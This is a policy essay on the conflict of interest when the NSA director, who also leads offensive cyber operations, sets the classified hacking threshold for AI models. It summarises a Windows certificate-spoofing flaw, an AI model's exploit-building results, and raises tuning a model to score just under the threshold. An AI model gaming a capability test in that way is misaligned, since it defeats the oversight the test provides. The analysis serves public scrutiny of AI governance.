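# Intelligence agencies that build cyber weapons and also set AI capability thresholds: the conflict of interest

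## An agency with two jobs, and what makes a conflict of interest

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computer networks to gather intelligence. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also decides which artificial intelligence (AI) models are dangerously good at hacking. President Donald Trump gave the director that task in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a model whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for early access. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues federal encryption standards.

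This overlap may create an institutional conflict of interest, in which an organisation's other goals could sway a judgment that people trust it to make impartially. The NSA was in a similar position when it advised on civilian encryption standards while trying to read other countries' encrypted messages.

### The two missions

NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes two kinds of work. One is foreign signals intelligence, intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The other is cybersecurity, chiefly for "national security systems", the government computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The same page says the NSA "enables computer network operations", the official phrase for hacking. Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) describes the agency more plainly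 as specialising in hacking and foreign eavesdropping.

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It is a "combat support agency", so it answers to both the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies. Rudd (2026), in *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told a House subcommittee in April that NSA intelligence, combined with military cyberattacks, had supported two recent operations. He also called the agency's development of AI tools "a constant, not an exception".

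The NSA has long argued that its two missions belong together. In 2004 it explained on its website that intelligence gives the country an information advantage over its adversaries and protection stops others from gaining one over it, so both serve a single goal, "information superiority". The argument also has a practical side, since people who break into systems for a living learn which weaknesses matter and how a capable attacker would use them. The agency's centre for securing AI systems, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, advertises this experience, promising to "bring a hacker mindset to defense".

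In September 2026 Rudd announced a restructuring of the agency into five new departments, for artificial intelligence, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Paul Nakasone, who ran the agency from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, called the overhaul "probably necessary" (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). It is unclear whether the departments will replace the existing divisions or sit on top of them, according to Electrospaces (2023), a website that revised its account of the agency's structure in September 2026. Either way, AI and cybersecurity will have separate chiefs who work under the same director.

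### The dual hat

That director also leads US Cyber Command. The two organisations have shared a leader since the Pentagon set up the command in 2010, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the command as "the military's offensive cyber organization", though it also defends military networks. The Senate confirmed Rudd to both posts on March 10, 2026, by 71 votes to 29. Rudd came from special operations and the Indo-Pacific Command and had what DefenseScoop (2026) called "a limited cyber background".

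The two organisations need access to many of the same foreign networks, but for different ends. An intelligence officer inside a network usually wants to stay there unnoticed and keep reading. A military commander may want to shut the network down, which tells its owner that someone was inside. Axios' *Lawmakers force NSA and Cyber Command to weigh divorce* (2022) reported the resulting argument over the dual hat. Supporters say that the organisations depend on the same skills and people, and that one leader has to balance the use of intelligence against its collection. Opponents worry that the two use intelligence in ways that often compromise each other. In a statement to senators, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd sided with the supporters and credited the dual hat with letting one person decide "at the speed of war".

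Several attempts to end the dual hat have failed. Trump came close in the last days of his first term, but military leaders resisted. His advisers revived the idea before his second term and dropped it in 2025, after senior officials concluded that a split would take too long and cost too much. That December, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the commander's responsibilities, which in effect preserves the dual hat, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Congress had already forbidden a split until Cyber Command could build or buy its own cyber tools.

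Because of the dual hat, the official who judges the AI models also commands people who want to use them. Rudd's statement to the senators, which Cyber Command published three days after Trump signed the order, lists "exploitation" among the activities that the command is already improving with AI.

### One flaw, two uses

The missions overlap most in the handling of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to break into a system. A flaw the NSA found in Microsoft Windows (CVE-2020-0601) shows how one discovery can serve either mission.

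Windows uses digital certificates to verify who a website or program comes from. Some certificates use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the owner keeps a number *d* secret and publishes a point *Q* = *dG* on an agreed curve, where *G* is a standard starting point. Nobody has a practical way to calculate *d* from *Q* and *G*, which are both public. The flaw was that Windows, when comparing a certificate with one it already trusted, checked that *Q* matched but didn't check *G*. An attacker could therefore submit a certificate with the trusted *Q* and a different starting point. If the attacker used *Q* itself as the starting point, the secret number would be 1, since *Q* = 1 × *Q*. The attacker could then sign anything as if they owned the trusted certificate.

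Up to this point, an attacker and a defender do the same work. Each has to find the flaw, understand it, and usually build a working demonstration to confirm it is real. An intelligence agency that kept this flaw secret could have disguised its spying software as a legitimate program, or posed as a trusted website and read the traffic. The NSA told Microsoft instead. Microsoft released a fix on January 14, 2020 and publicly credited the agency. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* (2020) presented this as the start of a new approach. The NSA's advisory, *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), urged everyone to install the fix at once because skilled attackers would understand the flaw "very quickly".

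A patch uses up a flaw. Once most computers have it, an exploit that depended on the flaw is nearly worthless, to the NSA as much as to anyone else. That is why some security specialists were puzzled by the disclosure. In Duo's *Microsoft Patches Flaw in Windows Cryptography Component*, Chris Morales of the security company Vectra wondered what made this flaw worth reporting when the agency had kept others for its "personal arsenal". Nor did outsiders know when the NSA had found it, and so whether the agency had used it first. (The government has a formal procedure for choosing between disclosure and secrecy.)

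A flaw kept secret can stay useful for years. The research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reported that they lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to build. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the sample was small and perhaps untypical. It also noted that RAND measured how often flaws became public, but the greater worry is that a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

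They also predate AI that can do this work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-days. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. If a search at that price can find a flaw that experts missed for 27 years, the average of 6.9 years is probably a poor guide to how long a flaw will stay secret now.

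The same researchers gave the model flaws from the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. It built working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at patching flaws. An agency responsible for both attack and defense therefore has two reasons to want such a model, and it also has reason to worry about who else gets it.

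### What the term means

In its technical sense, "conflict of interest" describes a situation and is not an accusation. The law scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, holds that the concept has long had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on the ties between doctors, researchers and drug companies, divides a conflict of interest into three parts: a primary interest, which is the duty that a professional's judgment should serve; a secondary interest, which could pull that judgment away; and circumstances that create a real risk of this happening.

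For the NSA, the primary interest is judging impartially how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. The secondary interest is the agency's wish for good hacking tools and for foreign targets that stay easy to break into. The risk comes from making one official responsible for both.

The concept does not fit the NSA perfectly. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, part of the same report, defines organisations' conflicts in financial terms. One of its examples is the University of Pennsylvania, where Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999. The university and some of its officials had financial interests in the company that developed the treatment, and the company had put $25 million into the annual budget of the institute running the trial. The NSA's competing interest, by contrast, is a mission that Congress and the president want it to pursue. But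 the report's general definition also covers secondary interests other than money, such as professional advancement, and treats most of them as legitimate within limits. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money largely because it is easy to count. An interest in hacking foreign networks therefore fits the general definition, but it is harder to measure and regulate than a financial interest.

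A more serious objection is that the NSA faces a trade-off between two proper duties rather than a conflict of interest. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's infection confidential and also protect the people the patient might infect, when neither duty plainly comes first. Much of the NSA's work does look like this, including the choice between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret. Setting an AI threshold partly looks like this too, because a low threshold slows more developers down and a high one allows more risk. But how well a particular model hacks is a question of fact, and the agency's wish to use the model should not affect the measurement.

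A conflict of interest is also distinct from the harm it might cause. Corruption, such as an official taking a bribe or letting a favour settle a decision, calls for investigation and punishment. Bias is a distortion in judgment, and either bias or a conflict of interest can exist without the other. Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies gain influence over their regulator, whereas the NSA's competing interest comes from inside the government and would remain even if no AI company ever lobbied the agency.

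A conflict of interest can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. The National Academies point to research suggesting that even small gifts can influence doctors, sometimes without their noticing. People affected by a decision often cannot tell whether it was right, or can tell only after the damage, so an official's request to judge the decisions and ignore the interests behind them is a weak defense. It is weaker still when, as here, the test is classified.

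To judge how severe a conflict of interest is, the National Academies ask how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. They also ask what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A conflict may be worth tolerating if the benefits are large enough and there are safeguards.

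The usual safeguards are to disclose the competing interest to the people affected, to recuse the conflicted person from the decision, and to separate the two functions by giving them to different people or organisations. A university can also ask another institution's ethics board to review a study in which it has a stake. Recusal would be awkward at the NSA, because the order gives the decision to the director by title, and the director leads both the intelligence work and Cyber Command.

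Another test from medicine favours the agency. Under the University of Rochester's policy on research in which the university has a financial stake, the case for going ahead is stronger when the people or resources involved are essential and hard to find elsewhere. Defenders of the NSA's role can make the same argument about its hackers.

### Why the first threshold is for hacking

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which an AI model is treated differently, for example by being reviewed before release. To set one, an evaluator chooses tasks, runs the model on them, scores the results and picks the score that triggers the different treatment. Choosing that score involves considerable judgment. Carlini and colleagues grade the crashes that a model can cause in open-source software on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of what the program does. Two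 older Anthropic models each reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten different targets. If a regulator set the threshold at the fifth step, only Mythos Preview would meet it, but all three models would meet a threshold of a single result at the third step.

Earlier government rules mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model, as a stand-in for its general abilities. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both set numerical thresholds this way. Hacking appears to be the first specific ability for which a government has set a separate threshold.

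The main reason is the arrival of models like Mythos. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported a fear that such models would reveal flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release and shared it with about 150 organisations so that they could start patching. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to go beyond finding flaws and assemble complete attacks.

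Hacking ability is also unusually easy to test. Software can automatically check whether a program has crashed and whether a memory error is real. An evaluator can run thousands of attempts on isolated machines without hurting anyone, which is hardly possible when testing a model's ability to help build a biological weapon.

The subject also suited a government that wanted to avoid regulating AI broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's approach to controls on dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation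 and Security*, leaves the director of the NSA to decide how capable a covered model must be and gives no figure.

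## How the NSA director decides which AI models are covered

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days from June 2, 2026 to set up a secret test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for showing the government new models before release. The order shares most of this work, including the design of the test, among several departments, but reserves one decision for Rudd, the director of the NSA.

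### Who does what

Three officials share responsibility for both tasks: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defense. The Treasury looks out of place here. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, suggest that after large cuts to the government's cybersecurity workforce it may be one of the few places with capacity left. In the text that the White House published, the work divides like this:

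| Step | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce Department through NIST |
| Make the "determination" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, other War Department officials "as appropriate" |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce Department through NIST |
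| Work out whether a model in development is covered | "The Federal Government", at a developer's request | Not specified |
| Choose the "trusted partners" | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

The determination is the only step that belongs to the director alone. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and NIST help build the benchmark, but the director does not have to consult them on the determination. CISA also helps build the benchmark, but it only advises on the determination. The director must hear the advisers' views but doesn't need their agreement, and the order contains no procedure for settling a dispute. Section 3 does not require anyone to report the result to Congress.

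The text is less clear about what the director determines. The sentence that gives the director this power begins "Such a determination", and the only determination mentioned before it is where to set the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold and "the Federal Government" then works out whether a particular model reaches it. Most readers interpret the sentence more broadly. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reads it to mean that the director also rules on individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the same view and objects that one official both writes the standard and checks models against it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Even on the strict reading, other officials would probably find it hard to overrule an agency that had set a secret threshold and knew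 the test results best.

### What a developer gets and gives

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", at their discretion, so developers may learn little about how their models performed. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". It also sets no deadline for answering developers who ask whether a model is covered, which WSGR Data Advisor warns could make it hard to plan a launch.

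If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first of these partners. News reports often count the 30 days back from publication instead, which is later. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could start on August 2, two months before the public's. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and the public's.

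The trusted partners are meant to use their head start to find and fix flaws, especially in critical infrastructure such as power, water and banking. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. It requires protections for the developer covering confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and the government's use of the model. But it leaves their details to the framework, including whether the NSA may use a borrowed model for its own operations.

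Section 3 ends with a provision that it may not be read as authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Those powers include export controls, and WSGR Data Advisor describes a covered model as "a strong candidate" for them.

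### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours before. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Breaking Defense quoted Trump saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", reportedly led the opposition. The final order cut the period to 30 days, which Sacks called "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

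The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found only one other notable difference. The draft had officials consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary, who is the NIST director's boss. Neither change reduced the NSA's role. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

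The companies therefore complained mainly about time. A shorter window limits what the NSA can do with a model before anyone else has it. But it also gives testers less time to find out what the model can do, and it doesn't change who sets the threshold.

### Two more memoranda in June

Trump signed two National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs) in the ten days after the order. One of them, NSPM-11 of June 5, directed all national security agencies, including the NSA, to get the most advanced models to their staff. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Biden administration had routed the testing of frontier models through NIST, while NSPM-11 "brings testing in-house". The national security agencies are to have their own benchmarks, testing methods and test range.

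NSPM-11 also sets stricter terms for companies that sell to these agencies. A company may not disable or substantially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over such restrictions. So a developer awaiting a decision on whether its model is covered may also be trying to sell that model to the agency making the decision.

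The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), issued as NSPM-12 on June 12, covers the government's classified and military computers. It confirms the director of the NSA as "National Manager" for these systems. When one is under serious threat, the director can use an emergency directive to order the head of another agency to take any lawful action to protect it. The director also sets minimum standards for the systems' encryption, and the NSA runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies their security. Much of this was not new, since the memorandum replaced directives from 1990 and 2022.

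NSPM-12 reduced the NSA's power in one respect. The agency had been issuing its own standing directives on these government computers, and the memorandum told an interagency committee to decide which directives to keep and turn those into committee rules. The NSA director's representative holds one of the committee's four seats, and the others belong to the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office, but the NSA supplies the permanent staff. The director does not need a committee's approval to set the threshold for private companies' AI models, only to consult others first.

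### What has happened since

The government finished the voluntary framework on time and then declined to publish it. The National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sent back joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the finished version with a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

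Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about that meeting. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and that a mixed group of officials would run the reviews instead of a single agency. The NSA director therefore has authority over the threshold but doesn't control the whole review.

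The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The order's definition, by contrast, depends only on hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight model could therefore exceed the NSA's threshold and still be exempt from the review.

Exempting open-weight models leaves a large gap, because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. Ferren and Nguyen note that researchers have already used open-weight systems to reproduce Mythos-style searches for flaws. But the exemption has a practical reason, since a voluntary review depends on cooperation and Chinese companies are unlikely to send the NSA their unreleased models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never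 going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That reason doesn't apply to American open-weight developers, who could take part. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

The government has not named the companies taking part. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, he did not disclose whether any developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model.

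Better evidence came from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, which sued four government bodies on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the arrangement. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) described the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without congressional oversight, which companies could release their products. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the first batch of documents ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out.

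On October 30 the government refused to release another 30 records, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list. One record is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another is a draft of the executive order dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

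Those 28 messages show the system was in use. Officials sent the first on June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, and the last on September 17. By then the government was treating at least one model as covered. The government also disclosed that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received. The "joint choice" in the order may therefore mean that a company proposes its own customers and the government approves them, though the list of records doesn't describe the procedure.

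Nobody outside the process has seen the benchmark, and the public doesn't know which tasks it contains, how the NSA scores them, where the threshold lies, or how many models have passed it. The NSA is not a defendant in the lawsuit, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark.

### Reports of models held back

The most serious claim about how the system works in practice came on December 6, when Axios co-founder VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but on the whole approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking".

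If the report is right, the government has been informally doing something close to what section 3 does not authorise. But VandeHei did not say which models the government stopped, when it stopped them or what legal power it used. VandeHei also attributed the slowing to the NSA and the rejections to "the administration", so it is unclear whether the NSA's director made any of these decisions. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported a denial from the agency. The agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption, a request that VandeHei's article also describes, and it may not have meant the denial to cover the reviews of unreleased models.

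An earlier case makes the report more believable. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return. Forlini reported this in August, and also reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. The export controls did not come from section 3, and it isn't clear that the NSA wanted them. According to Defense One, parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute.

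The June case also shows how a voluntary review could delay a model's release without a licensing rule. A company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product knows that the same might happen to its own if it refuses a request. It may therefore agree to another two weeks of testing even if the official who asks has no legal power to require it.

### Can a developer refuse the label?

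When the order came out, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said that only half the system was voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Koopman wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. Koopman argued that developers can neither see nor contest the classified benchmark behind the label.

This is right for a model that is already on sale. The order directs officials to assess "AI models" and does not require the developer's consent. The NSA could test a released model through an ordinary customer account. The order provides no appeal, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Koopman goes slightly too far in claiming that developers can't see the benchmark, because officials may share assessments with them, although developers can't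 compel them to.

The claim is weaker for a model that is still inside the company. Section 3 puts the decision on whether a model "under development" is covered within the voluntary framework, so a developer has to ask before the government decides. The government also "cannot assess what it cannot see", as Nguyen writes in the second half of the Ferren and Nguyen assessment, and only the companies can see what their unreleased models do. The NSA could guess from an earlier model or the developer's published results, but the order describes a benchmark test. A developer that stayed out of the framework could probably avoid the label until release, after which the label would be of little use for its main purpose, early access.

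The August framework covers only closed models, so a company can also escape the definition by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason. Still, the exemption is odd for a security policy, because a dangerous model is much harder to control once anyone can download it.

Koopman may also have underestimated the pressure to join the programme. Under the order, the label mainly leads to an invitation to share the model, which a developer can decline without penalty. But penalties could come from elsewhere. WSGR Data Advisor points to export controls and to the president's power to demand information from companies, which the Biden administration used on AI developers under the Defense Production Act. Lawyers writing in Mondaq concluded that taking part might be "closer to de facto mandatory", because staying out could damage a developer's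 reputation and attract national security scrutiny. A company that depends on foreign customers or government contracts may not feel able to refuse, even though the law allows it to.

### The case for secrecy

Some problems in the NSA's tests of hacking ability may draw on flaws or techniques that the agency knows from its own operations or from watching foreign hackers. Publishing those problems would reveal the flaws and techniques to other attackers. It would also show foreign intelligence services which methods the NSA can recognise, so they could switch to others.

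Publication could ruin the measurement too. Developers could train their models on the published tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models better at hacking in general. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could instead tune a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign spies could also use a public list of covered models and their scores to identify the ones most worth stealing.

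These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. An evaluator can publish its scale without publishing the tasks, as Carlini and colleagues did with their five steps for grading crashes. The voluntary framework is even less sensitive. The order calls for it to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use those rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, found the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

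The government's explanation for withholding the framework has also shifted. In August an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". This suggested that the framework was unclassified and that the White House preferred not to share it. By October the government was citing the privacy of internal deliberations and the exemption for classified national security information, and it warned that disclosure could do "grave damage". Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or the August official may have spoken imprecisely.

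People outside the NSA could check the benchmark while it stays classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

### The case for the NSA's expertise

VandeHei gives the strongest version of the argument for putting the NSA in charge, which is that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them and to cope with a sudden failure of encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, with tools the government has long kept secret.

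A benchmark score shows how many problems a model solved, but to judge whether the model is dangerous, an evaluator also needs to know how well defended real networks are and what foreign hackers can already do without it. A model that can break into a certain kind of system adds little to the power of a rival intelligence service that has been doing so for years, though it might add a lot to a criminal gang's. The NSA collects intelligence on these questions, so a civilian agency would have to ask it for the answers and would be relying on its judgment anyway.

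VandeHei's "only" is too strong. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). According to VandeHei's own article, AI companies told both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian AI testing unit inside NIST, when they made unexpected progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

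Knowing how to hack is also different from knowing how to test an AI model. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and supports the order's approach, writes that the national security community has "no established tradecraft" for this work and is still learning about frontier AI. A model that looks harmless in an isolated test can become a powerful hacking tool when someone connects it to other software and lets it run by itself. Its abilities can also change with every update. An agency that was slow to revise its benchmark would be testing new models against outdated threats. Nguyen worries that the threshold could be too high, but also that a low one would take up too much of the time of the few people who can do the testing.

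The NSA's expertise is a good reason to have it run the tests, but a weaker reason to let its director make the final decision alone, because the NSA, the Treasury and CISA already build the benchmark together and could set the threshold together without losing that expertise. Speed is the better argument for a single decision-maker. New models arrive every few months, and the government has at most 30 days with each one before the first partners get it, which leaves little time for three departments to argue.

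## How an offensive mission could bend the decision

The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at least six weeks before Trump gave its director the job of judging such models. The agency's use of Mythos since then is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

### What the NSA does with commercial models

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) first reported the NSA's use of the model on April 19, citing two sources. At the time the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was trying to cut Anthropic off. It had demanded the right to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations that had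 it were using it to search their own networks for flaws.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA had begun to explore using Mythos in offensive operations. The agency had first run the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for flaws, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Financial Times also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Their presence does not establish that they worked on offensive operations. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* noted that the newspaper's source did not describe the operations or say whether the engineers took part. It also quoted Jacob Krell, a security executive, as saying that cleared contractors had always worked alongside government hackers. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had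 publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

The New York Times added the most specific claim in August. According to Defense One's summary, current and former officials said the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding a weakness is a step short of breaking in, and it is unclear from the summary whether the NSA examined the real networks or copies. Nobody has shown publicly that the agency has used Mythos in a live operation.

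The evidence for defensive use is better. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly that Rudd had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, the official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weak points. The two accounts differ on how alarming the result was, but in both, the government ran Mythos against its own networks.

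The same article reported that the June export controls cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. Some analysts learned on a Friday that their access was ending. The red teams' access had come through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. One source thought the agency might still be able to use older versions under other arrangements.

In August, NSA deputy director Kosiba said publicly, "We want access to all the models", and promised to "take advantage of that". Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or borrowing one to test classified systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on June's NSPM-11 calls for "rapid onboarding" of models from several vendors. So the NSA openly wants the models that its director judges, and the president has ordered it to get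 them. Because the agency also breaks into foreign networks, it would be surprising if it wanted the models only for defense.

There is no documented case of this interest distorting a decision about a covered model. That is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the scores, the threshold and the framework are all secret. The interest could distort the threshold, the access window, the choice of partners, or the handling of any flaws found in testing.

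### Moving the threshold

An agency that cared only about defense would set the threshold by the harm a model could do, for instance at the point where an unskilled criminal could use it to break into a typical hospital's network. If the agency also wanted hacking tools, it might consider which models it wanted to get first, or which it would rather leave alone so that their developers could keep selling them.

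An outsider who sees only the label could not tell whether the agency had raised the threshold or made the test harder. Suppose the secret benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50. A model that solves 60 tasks gets the label, but a year later a new model of the same ability does not. The director may have raised the threshold to 70, or the testers may have replaced some easy tasks with harder ones, so that the new model solves only 40 and the threshold is still 50.

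In symbols, let *A* be a model's ability, *D* the number of points that the test's difficulty takes off its score, and *T* the threshold. The model gets the label when

*A* − *D* ≥ *T*, or equivalently *A* ≥ *T* + *D*.

The labels therefore carry information only about the sum *T* + *D*. Adding 20 to the threshold changes the same models' labels as adding 20 to the difficulty. Testers have an honest reason to make a benchmark harder from time to time, since a test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. They can also make it harder or easier without changing the tasks, for example by giving a model fewer attempts or better software tools.

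Someone with access to the scores could settle the question by running an old model on the new test. If its score fell by 20 points, the test got harder, but if it lost the label with the same score, the threshold moved. Outsiders don't have the scores, and in most cases they don't have the labels either.

They have also lost a public source to compare the labels with. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the civilian testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has published its own results and judged Mythos Preview a "step up" from other leading models. Its results could show that a model is unusually capable, but not whether the NSA agrees.

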